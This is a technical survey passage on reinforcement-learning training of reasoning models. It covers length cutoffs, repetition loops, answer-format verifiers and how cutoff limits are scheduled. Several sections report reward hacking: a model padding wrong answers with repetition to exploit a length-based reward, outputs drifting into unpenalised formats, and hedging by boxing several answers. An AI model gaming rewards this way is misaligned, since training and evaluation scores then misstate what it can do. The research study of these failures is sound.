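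The rule can also differ from question to question. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) describes a method that trims rollouts only on questions the model already solves reliably, where an unusually long output is more likely to be redundant than necessary for finding the answer. After sampling, the method identifies rollouts that are far longer than is typical for that question, using a threshold similar to a three-standard-deviation rule, and trims them if this would save a worthwhile number of tokens. It then scores the trimmed text again. If trimming removed the answer, the rollout counts as a failure, and a group that would have provided no training signal now favours the shorter answers.

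## Does the cutoff stop models from repeating themselves?

Any output that repeats itself until it reaches the cutoff gets a reward of 0, so training should make such outputs rarer. Truncation ratios fell in several of the training runs described earlier, which is consistent with this. But a truncation ratio doesn't show how many of the truncated outputs were stuck in loops, and a model can repeat itself a great deal and still finish before the cutoff.

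### Three kinds of repetition

In an exact loop, the model writes the same words over and over and never finishes. Restating is a milder form of repetition in which the model goes back over steps it has already done, often in new words, without adding anything. Re-checking also repeats a step, but to test the result, and it can be worth the tokens.

The boundaries between restating, checking and looping are blurred. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe a small model working on an AIME problem about sorting pairs of letters into two-letter words. The model restated several times, in varying words, that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. Later it settled on a few near-identical sentences making the same point and never stopped repeating them. On a problem about divisibility by 22, the same model made a mistake, reached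 a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake about five more times. The restarts looked like checks, but they couldn't help while the mistake remained.

Pipis and colleagues count an output as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appears at least 20 times. They also tried a looser rule, which requires a 10-gram to appear at least 10 times. The table gives the share of AIME outputs that each rule flagged when the software always picked the most probable next token.

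| Model | 30-gram, 20 times (%) | 10-gram, 10 times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 76 | 89 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 49 | 74 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 37 | 64 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 | 84 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 49 |

The researchers read outputs that only the looser rule had flagged and found nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. The strict rule avoids most of these but misses repetition in different words. The truncation ratio requires no text analysis, but it counts slow, sound reasoning as well as loops.

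*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a much broader definition of looping, which covers any output that has more than 20 self-correction phrases, starts again at "Step 1", repeats a step heading, or has more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. By this definition, 56.8% of an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME outputs looped before training. The looping outputs were right more often than the rest (25.9% against 16.1%), so these signs can't all be marks of failure. Training with one rubric-based reward lowered the looping rate to 48.1% but changed the kind of repetition, with self-correction phrases rising from 0.9 to 25.4 per output.

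### Where loops come from

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with 20 attempts per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws according to the model's probabilities. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping became less common as the temperature rose.

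Within a family, smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models learned from solutions written by QwQ-32B, yet the smaller one looped in 30% of its outputs and QwQ-32B in only 4%. A model that had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly would loop no more than QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. The training data probably contribute too, since written-out reasoning is full of backtracking and restating, and the ordinary chat versions of some of these models hardly loop.

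The researchers propose two mechanisms. One is a kind of risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in the training solutions, the next step forward follows with probability 1 − p and a return to an earlier point with probability p. Going back is easy to learn, but the model can't tell which of n possible steps is the right one. Its best fit to the data is then to give each of them a probability of

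(1 − p)/n

while going back keeps its full probability p. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each step forward gets 0.14 and going back gets 0.3. At temperature 0 the model always goes back, arrives at the same point and goes back again.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small network to find its way through a maze-like graph with five branches. At temperature 0, it moved back and forth between the start and the junction, and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They found a similar pattern in the letter problem. They cut the output off just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the small student model and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 graded the continuations and found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's.

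The other mechanism can cause loops even when no step is hard. If several choices are equally good, the model's small errors will favour one of them. They tend to favour the same one each time the model returns to that point, so it repeats the same path, as in the divisibility problem. In a version of the graph task built to show this, the network reached the goal 44% of the time at temperature 0 and about 99% of the time at higher temperatures. Changing the training examples to favour unvisited branches removed the loops even at temperature 0.

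Each repetition in a loop makes the next one more likely. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) measured how likely models were to keep repeating a sentence. After 200 repetitions, the sentence's next token typically had a probability of at least 99.7%. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 95%. If one token exceeds that threshold by itself, the system always picks it. Half the test sentences reached this state at every token after 5 to 71 repetitions, and from then on only the token limit can end the output.

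Raising the temperature reduces looping more than it fixes the underlying cause. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped, but they still wrote longer answers than their teacher. In the graph task with the hard junction, the network took about 67 steps, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

### What a cutoff penalises and what it misses

An endless loop almost always scores 0. But if a model works out 17 × 24 six times in a row and boxes 408 after 3,000 tokens, with a limit of 4,000, it scores 1, and training reinforces all six calculations. Even a loop long enough to meet the 30-gram rule takes only about 600 tokens, so a model that then stops repeating itself and answers correctly can still earn full reward. A lower limit leaves less room for both repetition and useful checks.

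Training may only weakly discourage endless loops on hard problems, where they are more common. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest AIME problems and 13% at the easiest. On the hardest problems, every rollout in a group often fails, so the loops go unpenalised. GRPO's division by length also weakens the penalty on each token of a long loop. Developers commonly sample training rollouts at a temperature of about 1, where exact loops are much rarer than at 0, so the loops that appear when people run the model at low temperatures may seldom occur in training. These three effects are deduced from how the algorithm works, and no experiment has tested how much each one matters.

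Pipis and colleagues compared Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model that learned from written solutions, with a version that also had a short round of reinforcement learning. The extra training did not reduce looping on AIME at temperature 0, where the original model looped in 43% of its outputs and the further-trained version in 45%.

However, the reward in that round combined a cutoff with adjustments for length and repetition. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), an unfinished output scored −0.5 for accuracy. A wrong answer scored between −1 and −0.5, with longer ones losing less, and a correct answer scored between 0.5 and 1. A separate repetition penalty, based on 5-grams that appeared more than five times, was about −1 for an output that consisted almost entirely of a loop. The software multiplied the accuracy score by 8/13 and the repetition penalty by 1/13. An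 endless loop therefore scored about −0.38 in total, compared with −0.62 for a very short wrong answer and −0.31 for a long wrong answer without repetition. On a question the model couldn't solve, looping scored better than a very short wrong answer and only slightly worse than a long one.

A correct answer still scored at least 0.31, so the reward did discourage loops on questions the model could solve. This mattered for Phi-4-reasoning because, unlike the other models, it looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. It would often find and present the answer, then repeat sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end. These loops survived the training, which is a mild reason for caution about relying on a penalty for unfinished outputs. But the training lasted only 90 steps, on about 6,000 problems and with a very low learning rate, so it may have been too light to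 change much.

### A cutoff that rescued a training run

The best evidence for the cutoff comes from *MR. Judge*, in which Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to reason about two to four candidate answers to a question about an image and pick the best. They first fine-tuned the models on long written reasoning, then used GRPO with a reward of 0.9 for the right choice plus 0.1 for correct formatting.

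The accuracy part of the reward rose steadily during this training, but the format part stalled or fell. The researchers looked at outputs that had scored 0 for format and found mostly repeated text and reasoning that was far too long or never ended. They suspect the models had seen few long texts in pretraining and handled them badly, while reinforcement learning kept pushing them to write more.

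Their remedy was to give a total reward of 0 to any output longer than 1,024 tokens, the limit that worked best. Both parts of the reward then rose steadily. This changed the incentives a lot, because an overlong output with the right choice could previously lose as little as 0.1 and now lost the whole reward. The rollouts used a temperature of 1, so runaway outputs can be common enough in training for a cutoff to have an effect.

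Pi and colleagues don't report how often outputs repeated themselves before and after the change, and their two failure types include long reasoning that wasn't repetitive. The rising format reward strongly suggests fewer runaway outputs of some kind, but it doesn't establish whether the models also stopped repeating themselves within the 1,024 tokens.

### Penalising repetition directly

A developer can instead detect repeated text and subtract points for it. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned to this method in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* after training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. They rewarded only correctness and limited outputs to 16,000 tokens. Outputs grew until they hit the limit, and accuracy fell because so many never finished. Cut-off answers earned no reward, but this didn't keep the runs stable.

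They replaced the reward with one that varies smoothly with length, which they call the cosine reward:

R = r_L + ½ (r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(π|o|/L))

Here r₀ is the reward for an answer of almost no length, and r_L is the reward for one that just fits the limit. Both values differ between correct and wrong answers, and an output that hits the limit gets a fixed penalty. Correct answers earn less as they get longer. Wrong answers also lose less as they get longer, which is meant to encourage the model to keep thinking when it is unsure. With this reward, length and training accuracy became more stable.

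The preprint *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, with enough training, the model exploited a reward that penalized longer wrong answers less. It lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. For example, if a wrong answer scores −1 at almost no length and −0.5 near the limit, padding it from half the limit to nearly all of it raises the score from −0.75 to −0.5. The word "alternatively" also became less common, a sign that the model was trying fewer new approaches. A pass/fail reward doesn't create this incentive, because a wrong answer scores 0 at any length.

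To stop the padding, the researchers penalised repeated n-grams. They applied the penalty to the repeated tokens themselves and made it fade quickly for earlier tokens, so it fell mainly on the text where the repetition began. A cutoff is much less precise because it penalises the whole output. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the repetition penalty shortened outputs and improved test scores. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it barely changed accuracy, which averaged 46.8% with the penalty and 46.9% with the cosine reward alone.

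Other attempts went worse. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason concisely, tried subtracting the share of tokens in repeated 3-grams from the reward. Outputs got shorter, but accuracy fell by a further 5%, 8% and 9% or so on GSM8K, MATH500 and the 2024 AIME. Mathematical working naturally reuses three-token strings such as "x + 1", and at full weight the penalty would take 0.6 points from a correct answer with 60% of its tokens in such strings. The paper suggests using longer n-grams and a smaller weight.

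Selecting against repetition also caused problems for *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the code-running model that did better when truncated rollouts counted as failures. Its training method generates twice as many rollouts as it needs and favours the cleaner correct ones. Shang and colleagues tried making it less likely to keep correct rollouts that the 5-gram detector from Phi-4-reasoning flagged as repetitive, but this hurt both output length and reasoning scores. Some flagged rollouts contained useful checks, such as running two similar pieces of code with different inputs to confirm a result. The team went back to rewarding only the final answer. They give no figures for the loss, but the example explains it well, because a program that counts matching text can't distinguish a useful check from pointless repetition.

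The cutoff has an advantage here because it depends only on length, so it doesn't penalise a model for rechecking its work just because the check looks repetitive. It penalises the check only if the output reaches the length limit before it is finished.

### Loop rates before and after training

Researchers have rarely measured a cutoff's effect on repetition directly. Tan and colleagues estimated that about 10% of their model's outputs were badly repetitive before they changed the reward, but they gave no matching figure for afterwards. The two clearest published series of measurements are from 2026, and neither isolates the effect of a cutoff.

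Liquid AI's small model *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* looped on 15.0% of a set of test prompts after fine-tuning on written reasoning, 4.3% after preference training and 0.4% after reinforcement learning. Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour one of them. When any of the candidate answers to a prompt looped, Liquid AI used that one as the answer to reject. The candidates always included one generated at temperature 0, where loops are most common. The reinforcement learning stage included a penalty on repeated n-grams and left overlong outputs out of the update, so a truncation reward can't explain the fall.

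*Jais 3* (2026) reports a similar sequence for a family of Arabic-centred models. After fine-tuning, the models looped in 13.8% of outputs on average, and a short round of preference training against loops cut this to 1.2% before reinforcement learning began. In later work on an early version of another model, Liquid AI reduced looping from 10.2% to 1.4%. This took about an hour of generating examples and one to two hours of training on a single processor. Longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops.

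Preference training has stronger evidence than a cutoff for reducing exact loops, and it requires few resources. Doing it before training with the cutoff would also leave fewer loops among the truncated rollouts. The cutoff's additional effect on loops after preference training is unknown. Measuring it would take two training runs that differ only in their length limit, one tight and one generous, with loops counted at several temperatures before and after each run.

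## How do models exploit the answer format?

A fixed answer format lets a verifier locate the final answer among thousands of tokens of working. Training rewards whatever satisfies the format rule as written, so outputs can drift into unwanted forms that the rule doesn't exclude, such as pages of text after the answer. Verifiers also sometimes reject correct answers because of how the model wrote them.

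### How a verifier finds an answer

Shang and colleagues' model, which runs code while it reasons, puts its answer between answer tags, with the number in a box. The verifier finds the tags and passes the contents of the box to math_verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions.

Many developers also normalise answers, or rewrite them in a standard form, before comparing them. For *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on 600,000 questions about charts, photographs, screens and diagrams. They used a language model to clean the stored answers by removing units and currency symbols, turning numbers into decimals and reducing multiple-choice answers to a single letter. The comparison depends on the type of question. Multiple-choice answers must match the correct letter, names must match the correct string, and numbers are checked with math_verify,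 sometimes with a tolerance.

The verifier also needs a rule for outputs with more than one answer. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24, boxes 398, notices its slip and boxes 408. It fails if the verifier takes the first box and passes if it takes the last. It also passes if any correct box counts, but so would a model that boxed ten guesses, one of them right. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) uses the last-match rule in one set-up for models that play text-based games. The model may discuss possible moves in plain text, but the software carries out only the move in the final action tag. The model can therefore change its mind without penalty, and it gains nothing by listing alternatives.

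### A loose format and a strict one

Tang and colleagues tested how much the format matters by training a 104-billion-parameter base model with two versions of the rule.

- Format A requires an opening think tag, the chain of thought and a closing think tag. Any text may follow.
- Format B requires an opening think tag, the chain of thought, a closing think tag, an opening answer tag, the answer, a closing answer tag and then the end marker.

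With Format A, outputs quickly got longer while the reward did not improve. Tang and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model gave its answer and then continued with garbled text instead of ending properly. With Format B, an output got credit only if it ended properly, which prevented the runaway growth. The researchers used Format B in all their later training.

They describe the model as exploiting the loose format, but the reward stayed flat, so the garbled text apparently didn't increase it. It may be more accurate to say that nothing discouraged the garbled text. Text after a correct answer shares that answer's advantage, so training makes it more probable. Their first stage of training also weights all tokens equally, which gives a correct rollout with a long tail extra influence.

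Format B adds both answer tags and the rule about ending, so the experiment changed two things at once. The garbled text came after the answer, which suggests that the ending rule mattered more. If only properly ended outputs got any credit, a correct answer must have earned nothing when the output broke that rule. But Tang and colleagues' formula simply adds a point for accuracy to a point for format, so a correct answer followed by garbled text could have kept its accuracy point.

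### Early answers and the cutoff

With Format B, any maximum length acts as a truncation reward, because a rollout stopped at the limit has no end marker. The clipping version of the cutoff is more lenient towards early answers. The table extends the first section's comparison to four attempts at 17 × 24, with a limit of 4,000 tokens and a verifier that uses the last box it finds.

| Attempt | Clip, then search | Whole output must end in time |
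|---|---|---|
| Boxes 408 at token 900 and stops | 1 | 1 |
| Boxes 408 at token 900 and rambles past the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Boxes 408 at token 900 but would change it to 398 at token 4,200 | 1 | 0 |
| Boxes 398 at token 900 but would correct it to 408 at token 4,200 | 0 | 0 |

With clipping, the second attempt gets full reward for the same behaviour that Tang and colleagues saw under Format A, and the third gets it for an answer the model was about to abandon.

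Unfinished text sometimes contains a correct answer, as it apparently did for the model capped at 2,048 tokens. This doesn't show that training teaches models to box an answer early and then ramble, and model outputs in Hou and colleagues' work got much shorter with clipping.

### Extra blocks of reasoning

In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on GSM8K with separate rewards for correct answers and format. The format reward only required the think and answer tags to be present, while the evaluation script required each to appear exactly once.

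Late in training with plain GRPO, the model began opening a new think block for each step. On a question about sheep in three cities, it worked out Charleston's sheep in one block, Toulouse's in another and the total in a third. The answer, 260, was correct, but the output broke the evaluation rule.

| Training step | Outputs that broke the evaluation rule (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 2,000 | 2.75 |
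| 2,500 | 6.875 |
| 3,000 | 46.625 |

These figures come from 100 test questions, probably with eight attempts at each, since they are all multiples of 1/800. The rise is far too large to be chance. As with the garbled text, the training rule gave no extra points for the additional blocks but did nothing to prevent them. The obvious remedy is to use the same rule in training as in evaluation.

Wang and colleagues propose a different method, which adds a small extra output layer to make the training rollouts more varied and discards it after training. To test whether this protects the format, they inserted redundant tags into successful rollouts for ten steps and then trained for another 100. The error rate rose from 0.125% to 0.875% under plain GRPO, but it stayed at zero under their method.

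This is weak evidence, because the rise is about six more faulty outputs in 800. In the earlier series, plain GRPO already had an error rate of 2.75% at step 2,000, so ordinary variation between runs may be larger than the difference in this test.

Shang and colleagues saw reasoning appear after the answer. Their model works in turns, writing code and reading the results, so it may use several reasoning blocks but only one answer block. Some rollouts gave an answer and then added redundant reasoning. The team left the reward alone and relied on its selection of cleaner correct rollouts, which uses a format penalty:

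penalty = 1 if there are no answer tags

penalty = min(1, (answer tags − 1) / turns) otherwise

A rollout with one answer block gets no penalty, and one with two answer blocks over four turns gets a penalty of 0.25. The software adds the share of tool calls that failed to this penalty, then favours correct rollouts with a low total when it chooses which half of the rollouts to keep. It samples wrong rollouts at random, so the model still learns from varied failures.

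The team preferred the selection rule to subtracting points because penalties for intermediate errors can lead to reward hacking and discourage exploration early in training. Under plain GRPO, the share of tool calls with errors in correct rollouts levelled off at about 10% for one model and 15% for another. With the selection rule, the share kept falling. These figures cover only tool errors, so they don't show how well the rule dealt with misplaced reasoning.

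### Boxing more than one answer

A model that can't decide between two answers could box both. Sarch and colleagues' reward discourages this. Apart from a penalty near the length limit, it is

R = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

The format score is 0 if the required tags are missing or the chain of thought is empty. For questions with short, checkable answers, it is 1 if there is exactly one valid box and 0.5 if there is no box or more than one. A second box therefore lowers the overall reward by 0.1 points.

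Whether halving the format credit deters a model from boxing two answers depends on how the verifier extracts the answer. A correct answer earns 0.8, and the format earns 0.2 with one box or 0.1 with two. If two answers each have a 50% chance of being right, boxing one earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Boxing both earns 0.9 if the verifier accepts any match, but 0.5 if it takes only the last box. Under the any-match rule, a second box raises the expected reward when it adds more than 12.5 percentage points to the chance of including the right answer. The halved credit is a precaution and doesn't show that models actually hedge this way.

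The penalty can still have a large effect on training, because GRPO-style methods divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts on an easy question are correct and the verifier accepts them all, but one has two boxes and so scores 0.9 instead of 1. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. These are the same advantages they would get under a pass/fail reward if that rollout's answer were wrong.

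Models can also skip the reasoning, because a plain pass/fail reward gives a correct answer full marks even without it. The rule against an empty chain of thought addresses this shortcut, but it only checks that the reasoning section contains something, so a few words of filler would satisfy it. Sarch and colleagues also left out datasets of questions with only two possible answers, where guessing is easiest.

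Some rewards penalize a missing box more than a wrong answer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a correct boxed answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for no box. Without the paper's extra penalty for length, the first section's four attempts at 17 × 24 would score as follows:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes 408 | 1 | +1.63 |
| Boxes 398 | −1 | 0 |
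| Reaches 408 but doesn't box it | −2 | −0.82 |
| Runs out of tokens without a box | −2 | −0.82 |

The update makes the attempt with the correct sum less likely and doesn't change the likelihood of the one with the wrong sum. This teaches the format quickly, but it encourages guessing and can reinforce wrong answers, as does scoring truncated rollouts below wrong ones.

### Correct answers that fail

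The simplest verifiers cause the most false failures. Li and colleagues use string matching to compare the text in the box with the stored answer, so an answer of 0.5 would fail if the stored answer were 1/2. Programs that parse mathematics avoid many of these errors, but Shang and colleagues report that current verifiers struggle to recognise (a + b)(b + c)(c + a) and (a + c)(c + b)(b + a) as the same expression. If another rollout in the group succeeds, a false failure makes the model less likely to repeat sound reasoning.

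To solve this, they trained only on problems with integer answers. They started with more than 100,000 problems and removed those with answers such as "The limit does not exist" or answers that combined a perimeter with an area. For the largest source, they had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 16 times and kept the problems where its answer matched the stored integer at least twice. They also dropped problems with answers so large that the verifier could run out of time.

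About 42,000 problems were left. The filtering makes the reward more reliable, but the model gets no practice at questions whose answer is an expression. The filter also removes correct but very hard problems that the 32-billion-parameter model couldn't solve twice.

Cleaning the stored answers can help even without restricting them to integers, though the benefit varies by type of question. In Sarch and colleagues' tests, it raised the average score on knowledge and recognition questions from 62.5% to 64.6%. Scores on charts and on science and mathematics questions changed by only 0.1 points.

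Forcing a question to have a numerical answer can also spoil it. Tang and colleagues print part of a model's attempt at a question that apparently asked for a vector identity in the form A · curl u − B · curl v, and then for A + B. In the identity, A is v and B is u, so their sum is a vector, not a number. The model points this out, supposes that the question's writer overlooked it, takes A and B to be 1, and writes that it will "wing it and go with 2." The question looks like one that somebody adapted for a verifier, and the model was guessing the intended answer.

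For harder problems, whose answers can take several valid forms, Tang and colleagues replaced the matching rules with a language model that checks whether the output agrees with the reference answer. This should reduce false failures, but it brings back some of the risk of reward hacking that led DeepSeek to prefer fixed rules. Because the judge has a reference answer, it has less room for error than it would when grading an essay. Sarch and colleagues also use a language model to judge open-ended answers, and instruct it to mark down outputs that comment on their own quality.

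### Base models and the format gate

A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may solve a problem without boxing the answer. Suppose it solves a question 30% of the time and boxes 10% of its answers, whether or not they are right. Under a format gate, only 3% of its rollouts score 1, and a group of eight gives no training signal about 78% of the time. If the verifier accepted answers in any form, that would happen about 6% of the time.

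Giving separate points for format avoids this problem, because rollouts with and without a box get different scores even when no answer is correct. Another option is to teach the format before reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues first trained their base model on examples of following instructions, calling tools and formatting its output, and deliberately left out long reasoning.

Base models can sometimes learn well under a strict format. Tang and colleagues used Format B from the start, with no earlier fine-tuning, and their 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.2% on the 2024 AIME after its first stage of training. Sarch and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter base model, also without earlier fine-tuning, and its average over 30 benchmarks rose by 12.9 points to 73.0%. Both rewards included separate points for format. Both base models were recent and may have seen many tagged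 or boxed solutions in pretraining, so smaller or older models could have more difficulty learning the format.

A model that learns the answer format can raise its score without reasoning any better. In the example above, a model that learned only to box every answer would go from 3% to 30% without solving any more problems.

Shang and colleagues' results are hard to explain by the model learning the answer format. After the formatting stage, their model scored 3.3% on the 2024 AIME and 57.4% on MATH500, where the base model had scored 62.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 80.6%. The model had already practised the format, so most of that gain must have come from better reasoning and better use of code.

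Another check is to grade the base model more leniently. Sarch and colleagues' base model followed instructions poorly, so on three benchmarks they used another language model to pick out its answers. Training still raised scores on those benchmarks by 5.3, 7.2 and 12.3 points, which suggests that the model learned more than how to present an answer.

The gain on ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can locate items on a screen, was much larger but is harder to interpret. The score rose by 61 points to 93.9%. Sarch and colleagues say the base model's coordinates were readable but pointed to the wrong places, so a missing format can't explain the low starting score. A misunderstanding about units might explain it, because the training reward uses coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and a model that worked in pixels would usually miss.

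Wang and colleagues' results suggest an easier check, which is to measure accuracy gains from the point where the model has largely learned the format. Their model had done so by step 100, so they used that version as the baseline for comparing output lengths and format errors. But the baseline in their main accuracy table is the untrained model, so the rise from 76.1% to 80.7% on GSM8K under plain GRPO could include some gain from learning the format. Using the step-100 version there too would remove most of the gain from format.

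## Where should the cutoff be set, and should it move?

A cutoff that is too low can stop a model from learning at all. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes this happening on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The first run had a 256-token limit, which every rollout hit. No output was complete enough to pass, so all the rollouts in each group failed, and GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

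A flat reward is easy to mistake for a fault in the algorithm, so Verma recommends checking three things before changing it: whether the rollouts finish, whether the verifier finds an answer in them, and whether scores vary within groups. By the third version of the run, the limit was 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of rollouts hit it, and the reward, which combined points for correctness and format, reached 2.96 out of about 3. Verma has no figures for the second version, so we don't know how low the limit could have gone.

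A limit of 1,024 tokens is plenty for Countdown but far too short for AIME problems, on which R1-Distill-1.5B averages more than 15,000 tokens. The limit's effect depends on how it compares with the length of the model's current outputs. Developers who want a model to learn to reason usually start with a limit well above that length and raise it later. Those who want shorter answers start below it and may lower the limit further.

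### Raising the limit as outputs grow

The usual argument for starting with a low cutoff is that training takes less compute. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) made DeepScaleR by training R1-Distill-1.5B with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which they raised to 16,000 at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520. According to *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, a copy of the model's documentation, the first stage ran on 8 processors and the second on 32.

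*DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the documentation for a later model from the same team, reports 2024 AIME scores of 33%, 38% and 43% after the three stages. The DeepScaleR documentation gives 43% as the score at the end of the second stage but 38% at the start of the third, so the 43% is probably an error. The second stage also doubled the number of rollouts per question from 8 to 16, so the longer limit may not account for the whole five-point gain.

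The first stage's gain is smaller than it looks. In the documentation, the score rises from 22.9% to 33%, but Luo and colleagues report 28.8% for the untrained model in their final comparison, and Hou and colleagues measured 29.4% with a 32,768-token limit. The starting figure is most likely lower because the 8,000-token limit cut off answers the model could have completed. If so, about 6 of the 10 points could have come from learning to finish within the limit.

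The same team trained DeepCoder-14B, a programming model, with a cutoff of 16,000 tokens and then 32,000, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 54% to 58%. That run filtered out truncated rollouts, so raising the cutoff during training can work without counting them as failures.

Shang and colleagues did count them as failures when they trained their code-running model in three stages.

| Stage | Limit (tokens) | Steps | Average rollout (tokens) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
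|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 300 | 1,000 → 4,000 | 3.3 → 72.1 | 0 → 64.2 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 85 | 4,000 → 6,000 | 72.1 → 77.0 | 64.2 → 64.8 |
| 3 (harder problems) | 12,000 | 125 | 6,000 → 8,000 | 77.0 → 80.6 | 64.8 → 69.8 |

The researchers kept the 8,000-token limit through early spikes in the share of responses cut off, and raised it only when that share had settled at around 10% and both the reward and the test scores had stopped improving. This rule seems sensible, though they had no parallel run that stayed at 8,000 tokens for comparison.

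The third stage complicates the case for longer limits. By the end of the second, the model was solving more than 70% of the problems in a batch on every attempt. Instead of raising the limit again, the team had the model make eight new attempts at each of the 42,000 problems and dropped those it solved all eight times, which left 17,300. The team also allowed 15 turns of writing and running code instead of 10. Outputs grew by another 2,000 tokens under the same limit, and the 2025 AIME score rose by 5 points, compared with 0.6 when the limit went up. A plateau can therefore mean that the problems have become too easy, in which case raising the limit won't help much.

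Training collapsed after step 510, and several remedies, including a longer length limit, failed to fix it. The team suspects that the model had reached the ceiling set by its pretraining.

Other developers have used much higher limits. Shang and colleagues report that MiniMax's limit rose from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in four stages, and Magistral's from 16,000 to 32,000 in three. The code-running model could start with a lower limit partly because its early outputs were short and it could use a program to do calculations.

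DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's length limit late in training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run of 10,400 steps, so the model trained with the higher limit for only the last 2,200. DeepSeek attributes the jump in length and accuracy at step 8,200 to this change, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. But the jump looks too sudden to be new reasoning skill, which would take many updates to build up. A higher limit immediately affects any model that was running into the old one. If 10% of rollouts had been stopping at 32,768 tokens and went on to average 50,000, the overall average would rise by about 1,700 tokens before the model had learned anything, and some of those rollouts would now reach a correct answer.

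### Lowering the limit in steps

ThinkPrune lowers the length limit in stages, an approach adapted from a method for shrinking neural networks that removes connections over several rounds and retrains the network after each. Hou and colleagues worried that a limit far below a model's usual length would damage its accuracy, so they trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000. They also trained each model with the 2,000-token limit from the start.

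| Model | 2,000 from the start | 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

The steps made R1-Distill-1.5B's answers 23% shorter at about the same accuracy, and raised DeepScaleR's accuracy by 1.5 points at about the same length.

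The rule for choosing which version to publish, which allows a 10% loss of accuracy, also chose the starting point for each new round. The comparison is always with the original, so the total loss can't exceed 10% even after three rounds. But the rule favours versions close to that limit, since those tend to be the shortest. The stepwise models also had three rounds of training instead of one, and nobody has checked whether the same number of steps at 2,000 tokens would have done as well.

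QwQ-32B's output became slightly shorter and slightly less accurate, which is what a tighter limit alone would produce. Hou and colleagues think the model can't maintain its performance when the limit is too tight, and they point to the sharp drop in its AIME accuracy at shorter lengths. Its average was 83.5% with a 4,000-token limit and 83.3% with a 3,000-token one, which doesn't support their claim that the 4,000-token limit gave worse results. If that claim were right, 4,000 would be a poor place to start.

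Two other explanations fit the results poorly. The first limit was less strict for QwQ-32B than for R1-Distill-1.5B, because 4,000 tokens is 46% of QwQ-32B's original average length and 39% of R1-Distill-1.5B's. Earlier reinforcement learning doesn't explain the difference between the models either, since DeepScaleR had been through it and still benefited. The comparison used one large model with untuned settings and found a difference of 0.3 points, so the safest reading is that the steps made no clear difference to QwQ-32B's accuracy.

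### A limit that depends on the question

DLER's difficulty-aware version switches between two fixed limits. Dynamic Outlier Truncation, the trimming method from *Anti-Length Shift* described earlier, works out a limit for each question from the model's own attempts. It applies only when every rollout in the group is correct. If μ is the average length of those rollouts and σ is the standard deviation, the limit is

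T = μ + 3σ, rounded down to a whole token

The software trims any rollout at least 32 tokens longer than T and scores what remains.

Suppose all 32 rollouts are correct, but 31 take 1,000 tokens and one takes 5,000. The mean length μ is then 1,125 tokens, the standard deviation σ is about 696 and the cutoff T is 3,212. If the cutoff removes the long rollout's answer, that rollout gets an advantage of −5.57 and each of the others gets +0.18.

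The rule needs groups of at least 11 rollouts, and the researchers used 32. In a group of G rollouts, no value can lie more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from the average. For a group of eight, that limit is 2.65, so no rollout could exceed the cutoff.

Lower thresholds are risky, because training collapsed when the threshold was one or two standard deviations instead of three. At three, the method trimmed fewer than 0.5% of responses, but even that reduced the variety of the model's choices enough that the team added a penalty on the tokens driving the change.

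The rule acts after the model has finished writing, so unlike a fixed cutoff, it saves no computing power during training and puts no extra limit on hard questions. The runs still had a fixed cutoff as well, at 8,000 tokens in the main set and 4,000 in a second set, so comparing the two sets is a useful test of where to put it. The table gives results on the 2024 AIME.

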